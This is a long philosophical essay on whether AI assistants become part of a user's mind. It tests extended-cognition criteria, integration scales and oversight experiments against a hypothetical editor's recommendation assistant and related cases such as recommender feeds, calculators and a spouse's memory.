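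The paper is about models, but both points also apply to Ana. Her assistant shows her a recommendation whether or not she asks for one, so a log would count every case as a consultation. A better test of constant use would put the recommendation behind a button and count how often she presses it. Even then, she might read the advice and disregard it. The random recommendations changed her acceptance rate by only 24 percentage points, so she may often have made up her own mind.

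### Maintainability

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, keeps Clark's three conditions and adds a fourth. The person must keep evaluating whether the external component is reliable, trustworthy and accessible, and the component must leave the system if it fails. Without this condition, a device that met the other three when someone adopted it would still count as part of their cognition however badly it later performed.

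Oliveira is thinking mainly of AI systems that gradually influence what their users want. Research suggests, for instance, that music recommendations can change listeners' preferences even when nobody designed them to. Oliveira therefore wants the human to remain in charge and able to switch the system off, and advises people to delay coupling themselves to AI until they understand it better.

Maintainability helps to reconcile trust with vigilance because a person can check a source without checking everything it produces. Ana could accept the assistant's recommendations without question day to day and review a sample of them every month. With Ana's prior consent, a tester could find out whether this works by making the assistant less accurate and recording how many weeks pass before Ana relies on it less.

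But maintainability seems too demanding as a condition for being part of someone's mind. Inga doesn't audit her memory, and nobody would say that it therefore stops being hers. Otto couldn't evaluate his notebook over time, since he would have to remember when it misled him, and he has the notebook because he can't remember such things. Oliveira's condition looks more like good advice about using AI than an account of what cognition includes.

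Ana's monthly review may also fail just when she needs it, because if her taste has moved toward the assistant's, she will find fewer faults even if its recommendations have not improved. Oliveira says that if the AI took over maintaining the system, it would have to remain subordinate to the human and have an off switch. Ana could then stop the assistant, but she would still need to know when to do so. A panel of other editors could tell her, but then the sensitivity to error would belong partly to the panel.

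### Twenty planted errors

Margondai and colleagues recommend testing human oversight by planting known errors and counting how many of them people catch. Suppose Ana has agreed to unannounced tests. The experimenter chooses 200 submissions on which a panel of editors agreed unanimously, and has the assistant give the wrong recommendation on 20 and the right one on 180. Ana catches 12 of the 20 errors by rejecting the recommendation.

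If she had caught only two of the 20 errors, she would seem to be treating the assistant much as Otto treats his notebook, which would strengthen the case for automatic endorsement. But the other 18 would have become wrong decisions, and her other knowledge of fiction would not have prevented them, so the case for integration in the epistemologists' sense would be weaker. If she had caught 19, the assistant would look well integrated with her critical abilities, but she would be scrutinizing its advice as she would a colleague's. Her actual rate of 60% is not clear evidence for either automatic endorsement or integration. With only 20 errors, the estimate is also imprecise (95% confidence interval about 39% to 78%).

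The rate means little without the number of correct recommendations she rejected. Someone who ignored the stories and overrode 60% of all recommendations at random would also catch about 12 errors. Suppose Ana overrides only nine of the 180 correct recommendations, or 5%. She can then tell good advice from bad, and she makes 183 correct decisions, three more than if she had accepted everything. If she had overridden 18 correct recommendations, she would have made only 174 correct decisions, six fewer than if she had accepted everything.

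The tester also needs to know what she did before deciding. Suppose the log shows that she read the story in three of the eight cases where she missed the error. She checked those three recommendations but reached the wrong conclusion, so only the other five misses are evidence of automatic endorsement.

If Ana trusted the assistant only where it is reliable, she would mostly meet one criterion on some submissions and the other criterion on the rest. The assistant predicts her decisions better on familiar kinds of submission than on new ones, so she might reasonably check the familiar ones less. Suppose half of the planted errors were on each kind. On familiar kinds, she read two of the ten stories and caught four errors. On new kinds, she read nine of the ten and caught eight. Her trust roughly follows the assistant's reliability, but she still misses most of the errors on the familiar kinds,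 where she endorses its advice. She catches most of them on new kinds because she doesn't endorse the advice automatically there.

The best evidence that a person can trust an assistant's advice and still catch its errors comes from the errors she caught without checking. Suppose that on familiar kinds of story she caught three errors without reading the story, because something in the assistant's report struck her as wrong, such as praise for a sentimental ending. She was ready to accept the advice until it conflicted with her own taste. Memory works similarly. Inga doesn't check her recollection of the museum's address, but she would hesitate if she seemed to remember that it was in the middle of the Hudson River. Clark allows for this by requiring only that the person endorse the information more or less automatically and not usually scrutinize it.

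A person can trust a system and still be sensitive to its errors if she would notice them without looking for them. Ana caught three of the eight familiar errors where she hadn't read the story, which is too few to show that she reliably notices them. Errors are also harder to notice with an AI assistant than with a notebook, because the assistant can support a wrong recommendation with plausible reasons taken from her past decisions. The assistant could help by marking the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Ana could then accept the unmarked ones without question and still catch most of the errors. But she would be relying on the marks, so the tester would have to make them inaccurate for a while and see whether she noticed.

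## Combining the results: thresholds, levels and dimensions

Ana's assistant influences her decisions. For familiar kinds of submission, its predictions match her decisions about as often as she makes the same decision twice, but not for new kinds. She checks its advice only some of the time. To turn such mixed results into a judgment, a tester can list them as a profile, use them to assign the assistant to a level, or require it to pass one test and then score the rest. The same results can look like strong integration under one method and weak integration under another.

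### Eight dimensions

Heersmink proposes eight dimensions, each of which describes the relation between a person and an object, not the object alone.

| Dimension | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | A road sign, which only informs the reader | A draft essay, in which each change prompts the next |
| Reliability (access when needed) | A desktop computer, for someone who is often elsewhere | A notebook its owner always carries |
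| Durability | A shopping list used once | An accountant's calculator |
| Trust | A Wikipedia article by unknown authors | A train timetable |
| Procedural transparency (ease of use) | An abacus in a beginner's hands | The same abacus in an expert's hands |
| Informational transparency (ease of understanding) | A laboratory image of separated proteins, to a layperson | A weathervane |
| Individualization | A public clock | Otto's notebook |
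| Transformation (change through use) | A sticky note | Written arithmetic, which people learn to do in their heads |

Even a single dimension can be hard to score. For example, a paper diary never runs out of power, but an online calendar is still available after its user loses a phone, so which gives more reliable access depends on what is likely to go wrong.

According to Heersmink, systems that score high on all eight dimensions are clear cases of extended cognition, and those that score low on all eight are clear cases of embedded cognition. He draws no line between them because integration comes in degrees and there is a large gray area. He also avoids the rule that anything that complements the brain is part of cognition, since it would include far too many things.

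The philosopher Robert Clowes suggested that transparency and trust matter most, at least for external memory. Heersmink replies that ranking the dimensions would lead researchers to overlook the lower-ranked ones, such as how an object changes its user. That is a good reason to record all eight dimensions, but a tester can do so and still give some of them more weight.

Adding up the scores without weights isn't neutral either, because the dimensions overlap. People tend to trust a notebook they have filled themselves and find it easy to use, so individualization can raise three or four scores at once. The list has also changed. Heersmink's earlier paper, *Mind and Artifact*, counted the amount of information exchanged and the speed of its flow as separate dimensions, so averaging that list gives more weight to the exchange of information than averaging the later one.

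Ana's profile is uneven. She can always use the assistant at her desk but never on a train. She has used it for six months and understands its reports easily. Its memory of her adds 13 percentage points to its accuracy on familiar kinds of submission but only one on new kinds, so it is much more individualized for the familiar ones. It isn't clear how to score the nine-point fall in her unaided performance, because Heersmink's examples of transformation mostly involve people gaining abilities. In one, a traveler uses a city map until she knows the streets, so a high transformation score there means that she no longer needs the map.

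None of the eight dimensions measures functional equivalence. Heersmink leaves it out deliberately, since he thinks external resources are often useful because they differ from the brain. But this means the assistant could be wrong about most new submissions and still have a good profile, as long as Ana kept trusting it.

Other proposals use fewer dimensions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) separates integration within a task from integration across repeated tasks. Ana and her assistant exchange little while she judges one submission, but its memory connects hundreds of her decisions, so she would score low on integration within a task and higher on integration across tasks. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things* (2024) objects that Heersmink's dimensions assume thinking is anchored in one person, whereas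 generative AI also produces ideas of its own. One of its two dimensions, depth, is how far the two sides continuously affect each other. Ordinary conversation has little depth because the speakers combine contributions that are already finished.

Asking users how they experience a device is not a substitute for these measurements. *Has your smartphone replaced your brain?* describes a questionnaire on how far people experience their devices as extensions of their minds. Ana might answer that her assistant feels like part of her even if she judged stories just as well with another editor's assistant.

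### The weight Heersmink gives to information flow

Heersmink (2015), in *The cognitive integration of scientific instruments*, scored four things that biologists use: a computer simulation of how proteins fold, a meter that measures acidity (a pH-meter), a laboratory notebook, and a workbench on which a researcher has arranged the equipment in the order she will need it. All four scored high on reliability and on both kinds of transparency, and low on transformation. They differed on the other four dimensions:

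| Object | Information flow | Durability | Trust | Individualization | Overall integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Reciprocal | Medium | Medium to high | High | Dense |
| pH-meter | One-way | High | High | Low | Shallow |
| Notebook | Reciprocal | High | High | High | Dense |
| Workbench | Two-way | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The workbench scores at least as high as the simulation on every dimension except information flow, yet Heersmink judges it less integrated. The simulation and the pH-meter each have five top scores, but he calls one dense and the other shallow. He must therefore be giving information flow more weight than the other dimensions.

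Heersmink argues that a researcher can reason with a notebook or simulation because she can change what it contains as she works. She can't do this with a pH-meter, because its reading changes only when the liquid does. He concludes that instruments of this kind can't be deeply integrated, so a one-way flow of information rules out deep integration whatever the other scores are.

This may be a sensible rule, and it resembles Palermos's demand for continuous interaction. But information flow can't be the only thing that matters. The flow between Otto and his notebook is only two-way, because what he writes next rarely depends on earlier entries, yet "Mind and Artifact" places the notebook in the higher region of the scale. Perhaps Otto's permanent reliance on his notebook makes up for this, whereas researchers rearrange their workbenches for each experiment, but the paper doesn't state how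 much weight each dimension carries.

### Zhao's five levels

Zhao also treats integration as a matter of degree, but divides it into levels. *E* is a ratio that compares the AI's performance with the person's.

| Level | What defines it | Zhao's examples | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Static | Storage only | Notebook, file system | Below 0.2 |
| 1: Reactive | Learning in one direction | Autocomplete, spell-checker | Below 0.2 |
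| 2: Coupled | Bidirectional adaptation | Copilot, personal AI assistants | 0.2 to below 0.5 |
| 3: Substitutive | Functional equivalence | Predictive scheduling, writing in the user's style | 0.5 or more |
| 4: Integrated | Coherence across several domains | A personal AI for many domains, which Zhao calls conjectural | 0.5 or more |

Zhao classes levels 0 and 1 as tool use and places the boundary at level 2, where the AI changes from a model of the person's thinking into a component of it. But Zhao also says that bidirectional adaptation, functional equivalence and causal coupling are all necessary for a system to be part of a person's cognition. Functional equivalence is present only from level 3, so a system at level 2 should still be a tool.

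The conflict also weakens Zhao's argument that the thermostat is excluded because it lacks functional equivalence. If a system can become a component before it reaches equivalence, Zhao needs another reason. A low value of *E* might provide one, but if a thermostat kept a house as comfortable as its owner could, its *E* for that task would be high.

Moving the boundary to level 3 would remove the conflict, but then Copilot and most personal assistants would count as tools. Zhao could instead keep the boundary at level 2 and drop equivalence as a requirement. That would suit defenders of complementarity, but Zhao's argument for counting an AI's work as cognition depends on that work playing the same role as the person's own thinking.

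Zhao's account of workplace AI raises a similar problem. Some companies turn an employee's messages, procedures and decisions into an AI agent that answers colleagues on the employee's behalf. Zhao writes that this process satisfies all three criteria, but rates current versions at level 0 or 1 because they are built from a snapshot of the employee's past work. The low rating seems right, but the claim that the process satisfies all three criteria seems wrong, because an agent that had stopped learning would not meet the criterion of bidirectional adaptation.

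### One ratio for Ana's assistant

Zhao defines the ratio as

*E*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ φ(*c*ᵢ, AIₜ) / Σ *w*ᵢ φ(*c*ᵢ, human)

Here φ is the same performance score as in Zhao's test of equivalence, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of the function *c*ᵢ. The formula divides the weighted sum of the AI's scores at time *t* by the same sum for the person. Zhao uses records from before the AI arrived to set the weights by how often the person uses each function and how much depends on it. Zhao also asks researchers to report how *E* changes under other plausible weights.

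Suppose 80% of the submissions Ana received before she had the assistant were of familiar kinds and 20% were of new kinds. Putting in the scores from the equivalence test gives

*E* = (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.60) / (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.78) = 0.712 / 0.796 ≈ 0.89

That is well above 0.5, the cut-off for levels 3 and 4. Yet the assistant clearly failed the test of equivalence on new kinds. This failure doesn't show in the average because new kinds have only a fifth of the weight. Other weights wouldn't reveal it either, since *E* would be 0.60/0.78, or about 0.77, even if new kinds had all the weight.

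The cut-off is also too easy to reach. A coin toss would match half of Ana's decisions on both kinds of submission, which gives an *E* of 0.5/0.796, or about 0.63. By the numbers alone, the coin would be at level 3. One remedy is to subtract the 50% expected by chance from every score. The coin's ratio then falls to zero and the assistant's to about 0.72. On new kinds of submission alone, the assistant's ratio is only 0.10/0.28, or about 0.36.

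*E* also doesn't depend on whether the assistant affects Ana. An identical copy that saved its recommendations in a file she never opened would make the same predictions and also score 0.89. Zhao would call the copy an accurate external model because it lacks causal coupling. A tester therefore can't assign a level from the ratio alone and has to establish coupling and adaptation separately.

The result depends even more on which functions the tester includes. Suppose the tester considers everything Ana does with her mind in a working week and gives judging submissions a tenth of the weight. If the assistant does none of the rest and she does it all about equally well, *E* falls to about 0.09, which is in the range for tools, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

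*E* can exceed 1, although Zhao states that it lies between 0 and 1. An assistant that always predicted Ana's stable opinion would match 88.7% of her decisions on familiar kinds, compared with her own 80%, giving a ratio of about 1.11. A pocket calculator would score above 1 for most people's arithmetic without adapting to anyone. Zhao gives no argument for the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, so they are best treated as provisional.

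### A required test followed by a scale

Biempica's *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* (2026) combines two methods. The tester first checks for mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the AI's memory, context or training alters the person's reasoning, and that changing the person's goals or prompts alters what the AI does. If the AI passes, the tester scores it on Heersmink's eight dimensions. Biempica hypothesizes that a person and an AI form an extended cognitive system if the AI passes the first test and the two are highly integrated across multiple dimensions.

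Because the test is required, high scores elsewhere can't make up for a missing causal connection. The copy of the assistant that writes to an unopened file would fail, since altering its memory would not change what Ana thinks. Ana's own assistant has already passed both halves of the test.

Kaplan and Craver offered their versions of the test as sufficient, not necessary. Biempica instead treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, which needs its own argument. If passing were sufficient, the eight scores would be unnecessary, except perhaps to show how closely integrated the part is.

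The gate also excludes very few chatbots, because changing a prompt nearly always changes the output, and changing the output often changes what the user thinks. Most of the decision therefore depends on the scale, and Biempica doesn't say how high a score has to be or on how many dimensions. If a system needed top scores on at least five of the eight dimensions, both the simulation and the pH-meter in Heersmink's laboratory would qualify.

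A tester could also count the same evidence twice. Kirchhoff regards mutual manipulability as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, which Heersmink places at the top of the information-flow dimension. An AI that passed the gate might then get credit for the same interaction on the scale. The overlap is probably only partial, because a pH-meter could pass the gate even though Heersmink classes its information flow as one-way. Asking a researcher to measure a liquid changes the reading, and changing the reading changes her conclusion. A tester can avoid most of the double counting by using interventions for the gate and scoring information flow by how often each side responds to the other within a task.

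### Choosing a method and stating the weights

A profile is the most useful method for understanding or improving a system. It would show Ana's software company that the assistant has learned little about how she judges new kinds of story, whereas an *E* of 0.89 would suggest there was little left to fix. It also suits research on how a relationship changes over time, because trust can fall while ease of use rises.

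Levels are better for comparing many products or following one product through several versions, because a reader can't study eight scores each time. They are informative only if a system has to meet every condition for its level, so that high scores on some conditions can't offset a failure on another. *E* can then measure progress within a level.

A gate followed by a scale suits someone who must give a yes-or-no answer, because the gate sets what a system must do before anyone considers its other merits. The tester should be prepared to defend the gate as a necessary condition. For Zhao, the gate is passing all three criteria, not just mutual manipulability.

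None of these methods shows whether Ana is better off with the assistant. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) measures the gain from working together as the pair's score minus the better of the two solo scores, divided by that better solo score. Suppose the panel of editors judges 78% of the assistant's own recommendations on familiar kinds to be sound. Ana now scores 66% alone and 82% with the assistant, so the gain is (82 − 78)/78, or about 5%. The gain is positive even though her unaided score has fallen from 75% to 66%. The paper therefore holds that no single measure is enough, and it interprets the gain alongside measures of dependence and of change in the person's own ability.

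Whichever method a tester chooses, other people need enough information to reach a different verdict from the same results. A report should therefore state:

- the capacity, the period and the comparison, including which functions the tester left out
- each result separately, with its margin of error and the score that guessing would achieve
- which conditions a system must meet, and which only add to its score
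- the weights, the reasons for them, and whether the tester chose them before seeing the results
- how far the verdict changes under other reasonable weights
- which conditions nobody tested, since an untested condition is not a failed one

In Ana's case, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reflect only how often each kind of submission arrives. Another editor might argue that new kinds matter four times as much, because a magazine makes its name by discovering unfamiliar writers. The two kinds would then have equal weight, and *E* would fall from 0.89 to 0.85. If the editor instead argued that the assistant must be equivalent on each kind separately, the 60% on new kinds would be enough to reject it.

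## Cases where the conditions disagree

The table applies the conditions to six cases. "Equivalence" here means doing the same job at a coarse grain.

| Case | Causal coupling | Mutual manipulability | Functional equivalence | Bidirectional adaptation | Trust and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes, if the activity includes writing | Yes | Otto adapts; the notebook arguably does | Yes |
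| A model that predicts a person but never interacts with them | No: only the person affects the model | No | In its predictions | Model only | No |
| A recommendation feed | Yes | Yes, for choosing what to watch | Doubtful | Yes | Easy access, variable trust |
| A calculator, or pen and paper | Yes | Yes | Same results, different method | User only | Yes, if always at hand |
| A thermostat | Yes, with the house | Yes, for keeping the house warm | No | Arguably, with the house | Yes |
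| A spouse who remembers appointments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |

The spouse does best, although few people would say that one spouse is part of the other's mind.

### Otto's notebook

Otto's notebook meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions and provisionally meets Kaplan's, but Zhao classes it as mere storage because it doesn't learn. The disagreement depends partly on whether the notebook counts as adapting when Otto rewrites its entries.

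There is a reasonable case that Otto's notebook adapts to him. After a few years, it contains what he needs in an order he can follow, and would be little use to anyone else. Otto makes the changes by hand, but Inga's memory also changes only because other processes in her brain act on it. If Otto and his notebook are one system, that system is changing itself, but whether they are one system is the point in dispute.

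*Patrolling the mind's boundaries* (2020) makes the best case against counting notebook entries as beliefs. A person's beliefs normally adjust to one another. If Inga learns that the museum has been demolished, she stops believing that it is on 53rd Street and that its café makes good coffee, without going through her beliefs one by one. The paper describes a man named Waldo, whose memory problems are milder than Otto's. He has written the address and a note about the café's lattes in his notebook. When he hears about the demolition, he remembers it, but both entries stay as they were. Otto might have the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20. If his entries are beliefs, he believes both, and nobody could predict from those beliefs where he will walk.

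According to the paper, updating by hand could count as long as the updates happen, since people sometimes revise the beliefs in their heads slowly and deliberately too. If Waldo checked every page whenever he wrote a new sentence, his entries might qualify as beliefs, but the paper treats it as doubtful that anyone does this. A tester could tell Otto that the museum has closed and count how many of ten related entries he corrects within a week. Software that found and corrected those entries for him would do better, so digital notes could be a stronger candidate than paper ones.

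Zhao requires a system to learn how its user makes decisions, so Otto's notebook would fail even if it were perfectly updated. That requirement seems wrong for a memory, since Inga's memory of an address doesn't learn how she makes decisions either. A fairer test is whether the notebook is updated as Otto learns new things. Clark and Chalmers mention only that he might modify an entry slightly on occasion, which is probably not enough.

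### A model that never meets the person

Suppose a company trains a model on years of a woman's purchases and messages, but uses it only for internal research. The model might represent her accurately. Zhao cites a 2015 study in which computer models predicted people's personalities from traces of their behavior more accurately than human judges, including close acquaintances.

A functionalist might say that the model carries out part of her thinking, because it reaches the same decisions as she does in the same situations. Zhao comes close to this view, saying that a coupled AI, once disconnected from its user, becomes an "autonomous replica" that can still carry out the person's cognitive functions.

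The company's model replicates this woman's judging, but it is not part of her thinking because it is not coupled to her. Deleting it would change nothing she does, whereas Inga goes to 53rd Street because of what she remembers. The lack of coupling makes this the easiest of the six cases.

### The recommendation feed

If the company starts using the model to choose which videos she sees, the model becomes part of a recommendation feed. The feed and what she watches then affect each other, and over months her taste may change as well, so coupling and adaptation are both present.

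There is also some case for equivalence, because deciding what to watch involves thinking of options and narrowing them down, and the feed does both. Zhao says that such systems predict people's choices with high accuracy, often suggest things people would not have named themselves, and already approach the threshold for equivalence for preferences.

But that accuracy may come from the feed's own influence. Evaluators usually hide some of a person's past choices and check whether the system can predict them, according to *Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015). If the system recommended those items, it may score well even if they don't reflect the person's taste. Suppose our viewer likes documentaries and thrillers equally, but the feed shows her only thrillers. She watches thrillers, so a feed that predicts thrillers is always right. The paper models users who either choose for themselves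 or follow recommendations. If they rely on the system too heavily, they reveal so little of their own taste that its recommendations may be no better than random draws.

A fairer test would give her an unranked list and compare her choices with the feed's. Even then, the feed might not be selecting for what she wants, which is something worth watching. A feed designed to maximize viewing time selects whatever keeps her watching. If she often regrets what she watched, the feed isn't doing the job her own judgment does. A feed that applied standards she had set herself would more plausibly count as part of how she chooses.

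### A calculator, and pen and paper

To multiply 347 by 28 on paper, a person works out 347 × 8 = 2,776 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, writes both down, and adds them to get 9,716. Each line she writes affects what she does next, so paper does better on coupling than a calculator, where she just types in two numbers and reads the answer. But the calculator does better on equivalence because it does the multiplying itself, while paper only keeps the digits in place as her brain does each small step.

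For Clark and Chalmers, a calculator can count as part of a person's cognition if it is always at hand, like a slide rule on an engineer's belt. Defenders of complementarity value such tools because they work differently from the brain. As Osler describes this view, the cognitive process emerges from the interaction between person and tool, and would be different without the tool.

Adams and Aizawa reply that mental and written arithmetic are not the same cognitive process, because they use different representations and processes. *Patrolling the mind's boundaries* opposes extended belief but does not require beliefs inside and outside the head to share representations and processes. It accepts only that such differences might matter to whether the same kind of processing happens in both places.

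The demand that cognition work as it does in the brain also causes trouble for Adams and Aizawa, who accept Diva's silicon circuit as extended cognition. If the circuit divides by a calculator's method instead of the brain's, they must either deny that its work is cognitive or accept that cognition can work differently from the brain. If they accept this, their remaining objection to counting a calculator as part of its owner's cognition is that the owner has to press buttons and read a screen.

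The paper seems more like part of her cognition than the calculator does. An explanation of how she reached 9,716 on paper has to mention the written digits at almost every step. When she uses the calculator, her part in the multiplication ends once she has typed in the numbers.

### The thermostat

Zhao excludes the thermostat using only the functional equivalence condition. But Zhao's other conditions concern a system's relationship with its user, not with a building. An ordinary thermostat learns nothing about how the homeowner makes decisions, so it also fails the bidirectional adaptation condition.

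A thermostat that learns is harder to exclude. Suppose it has learned that the homeowner wants 20°C on damp Sundays but only 18°C on dry ones. It predicts what she would want in new kinds of weather and adjusts the heating before she feels cold. In time she stops thinking about the heating, and when the device breaks, a standard one leaves her uncomfortable for weeks. If the learning thermostat's record of her preferences also matched the way she compares different kinds of day, Zhao would have to accept that it had taken over a small part of her thinking.

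The thermostat may merely have saved her from thinking about warmth, but the same could be said of an AI assistant that plans someone's day. The thermostat sounds like an absurd example because it is so simple, but none of the conditions requires a system to be complicated.

### The spouse who remembers appointments

Suppose Maya keeps track of appointments for herself and her husband, Tom. When a friend invites them to dinner on Friday, Tom leaves it to Maya to remember. Clark and Chalmers accept that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could play the same role for the other as Otto's notebook does for him. They even suggest that a waiter at someone's favorite restaurant might store that person's beliefs about their favorite meals.

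Maya's memory also meets conditions that Otto's notebook fails. It shows interference and the generation effect, which Rupert considers central to human memory, and it has the non-derived content that Adams and Aizawa require. Her remembering is clearly cognition, so the dispute is about whether any of it is part of Tom's cognition.

The best reason not to count Maya's memory as part of Tom's cognition is that she can change her mind without him. Suppose she cancels the dinner and hasn't told Tom yet. If her memory held his beliefs, he would now believe that the dinner was off, even though he is out buying wine for it. Someone could secretly alter Otto's notebook too, but that would be tampering, whereas Maya is just changing her own plans.

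Another description comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of transactive memory, in which memory can belong to a group whose members divide up the work of storing and retrieving information. Heersmink and Sutton (2018), in *Cognition and the Web*, explain the theory with the example of a couple trying to recall a show they saw on their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. The wife remembers that the actor John Hanson was in it, the husband then says "Desert Song", and she recognizes the title, which neither seemed to know when they began.

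On this account, the couple remembered the title together, without either spouse's memory becoming part of the other's. This describes Maya and Tom better than saying that she is part of his mind, provided that she also relies on him. Heersmink and Sutton use mutual reliance to distinguish couples from people who rely on the web, since the web does not depend on its users.

### When one condition spoils the test of another

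A person's lasting adaptation to a system can inflate the system's score for prediction, as influence did with the recommendation feed. Suppose an editor uses a program that always recommends declining stories longer than 5,000 words and accepting the rest. At first, she and the program agree on 60 of 100 test stories. After six months of seeing its recommendations, she judges the same stories again without them and agrees with the program on 75. The program has not changed, so the entire increase comes from her. A tester who saw only the second score might think the program had learned her taste.

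One of Zhao's formulas has this weakness. It says that a person and an AI have converged when

*d*(**h**ₜ, **a**ₜ) < ε for all *t* > *T*

Here **h**ₜ and **a**ₜ are lists of numbers representing what the person and the AI produce at time *t*, *d* is the distance between them, ε is a threshold and *T* is the time by which they have converged. The distance shrinks when either one moves toward the other.

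If the tester compares the program with a fixed baseline, the decisions the editor made before she used it, the score stays at 60. Zhao's test of equivalence uses a fixed human baseline, written *H*₀, but only for the person's own score. Drift will still raise the AI's score if the tester counts matches with the editor's current decisions, so the tester must also compare the AI's predictions with the decisions she made before using it.

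But a fixed baseline penalizes a system for keeping up with someone who has changed. If the editor comes to like long stories for reasons of her own and a learning assistant follows her, it will match her new decisions better than her old ones. To account for this, the tester can keep a copy of the assistant from the first day and compare both versions with her old and new decisions. If the original version matches her new decisions better than her old ones, she has moved toward it. The assistant may also have learned about her, in which case the current version will match her old decisions better than the original did.

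None of these comparisons shows why the editor changed. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations, one with a summary of a survey they had filled in, or one with no information about them. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did. Someone who had studied only the personalized chatbots might have attributed all of these changes to personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information, but the study was too short to show lasting changes in judgment.

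A different baseline allows for changes that would have happened anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses two benchmarks for a feed: the preferences the user started with and those they would have developed with random recommendations. Nobody can observe the second set, so the method estimates it. According to the paper, real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways than its model assumes.

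It would also be a mistake to assume that growing similarity always comes from the person. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured who adopts whose words in conversations with ChatGPT. The score for speaker B adapting to speaker A on some feature, such as a particular noun, is

*P*(B uses it | A has just used it) − *P*(B uses it)

A positive score means that B uses the word more often than usual when A has just used it. For common nouns in English, ChatGPT averaged 0.442 and its users 0.141, not far above the 0.103 to 0.132 for people talking to other people. So ChatGPT did most of the adapting. The conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Also, repeating someone's words within a conversation is not the same as coming to judge things the way they do.

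Endorsement can also make a test of equivalence unreliable. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI's version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. Perhaps it did, or perhaps they had adopted an opinion they had just read. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which combines 19 interviews with an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found that AI suggestions often set the direction of people's ideas while the writers felt fully in control. Asking Ana whether she would have given the same reasons as the assistant is therefore a poor test, unless she writes down her own reasons before seeing the assistant's.

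### The verdicts on Ana's assistant

Ana's results give different verdicts under different approaches:

| Approach | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers on belief | She checks much of its advice and never endorsed that advice in the past | Its advice is not among her beliefs; her recorded decisions might be |
| Palermos | Whether they keep responding to each other | Part of her thinking only while she argues with it |
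| Kaplan | Its memory and her decisions change each other | Part of how her judging develops over months; single judgments untested |
| Krickel | She also judges work without it | Not part of her cognition |
| Zhao's three conditions together | It fails equivalence on new kinds; nobody has tested mutual dependence | A tool for new kinds; undecided for familiar kinds |
| Zhao's ratio alone | A high average score | Level 3, the level of functional equivalence |
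| Complementarity | It reminds her of decisions she has forgotten | A good candidate |
| Heersmink's dimensions | An uneven profile | In the gray area |
| Rupert | It contributes to one capacity among many | Outside her cognitive system |
| Adams and Aizawa | It probably works unlike a human brain | A tool |

The result based on the ratio alone deserves the least weight, since a coin toss would reach the same level. The assistant's pass on familiar kinds of submission is also weaker evidence than it looked. It passed by less than half a percentage point, and the experimenter tested equivalence after Ana had used it for six months. She may have drifted toward its habits by then, and even slight drift could account for the margin. Comparing the assistant's predictions with decisions Ana made before she had it would help show whether drift explains the pass.

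Erasing the assistant's memory of Ana made its predictions for familiar kinds of submission much worse, so it has learned something about her, and drift toward a generic model can't explain everything. The evidence supports a narrow claim that this memory has contributed to how her judgment of familiar kinds has developed over these months. It doesn't support a similar claim about new kinds, and it doesn't show that the assistant's advice is among her beliefs or that the assistant is part of her mind as a whole.

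Two of the missing experiments could change this verdict. One would freeze what some editors' assistants learn, and the other would alter what Ana's assistant retrieves for a particular poem. If both succeeded, Zhao and Kaplan would each have more reason to count the assistant as part of how Ana judges familiar kinds of poems. Adams and Aizawa would have no reason to change their minds, because neither experiment examines how the assistant works inside.

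### Four different questions

The approaches conflict partly because they answer different questions. Causal coupling and mutual manipulability help show what explains a person's behavior. Functional equivalence concerns whether something resembles thought. Removing a system or swapping it for another shows what the person would lose. Trust, past endorsement and sensitivity to error help show whose belief or knowledge something is.

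The answers can easily differ. The company's unused model resembles its subject's thinking but explains nothing she does. Ana would lose a working day in a power cut, but electricity doesn't resemble judging. Maya's memory is certainly thought, and it explains why Tom turns up to dinner on Friday. He would miss appointments without her, but until she tells him the time, the knowledge seems to be hers.

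One response is to require that a system meet every condition, much as Zhao requires all three of his. This excludes most doubtful cases, but also Otto's notebook, the Tetris button and possibly parts of ordinary minds. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, a normal person who always recalls people's names correctly but never trusts the names that come to mind. If automatic trust were necessary, Dotto's own memory for names would not be part of his cognition.

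Another response is to accept any sufficient set of conditions, but one is hard to find. Coupling and mutual manipulability together count the thermostat as part of a person's cognition, if the activity is keeping the house warm. Adding equivalence excludes the thermostat but still includes Maya. To exclude her, we would have to add that the process belongs to Tom, which is what we wanted to use the conditions to determine.

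### One verdict or several

It seems better to give separate verdicts for separate purposes. A psychologist who wants to predict which appointments Tom will miss should study the couple. A teacher deciding how much credit a student deserves should ask what the student knows and which errors the student would notice, even if the phone is a large part of the explanation for the student's answers.

Some practical questions can be answered without deciding whether a system is part of someone's mind. Suppose the software company plans to close Ana's account. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that systematically disrupting something a person reasons with requires a justification proportionate to what the disruption cuts off, even if the thing only supports their thinking. On that view, the company would have to consider what Ana stands to lose, whether Clark or Rupert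 is right. Margondai and colleagues likewise think the practical questions about AI are what a person and an AI achieve together and how working with the AI affects what the person can do without it.

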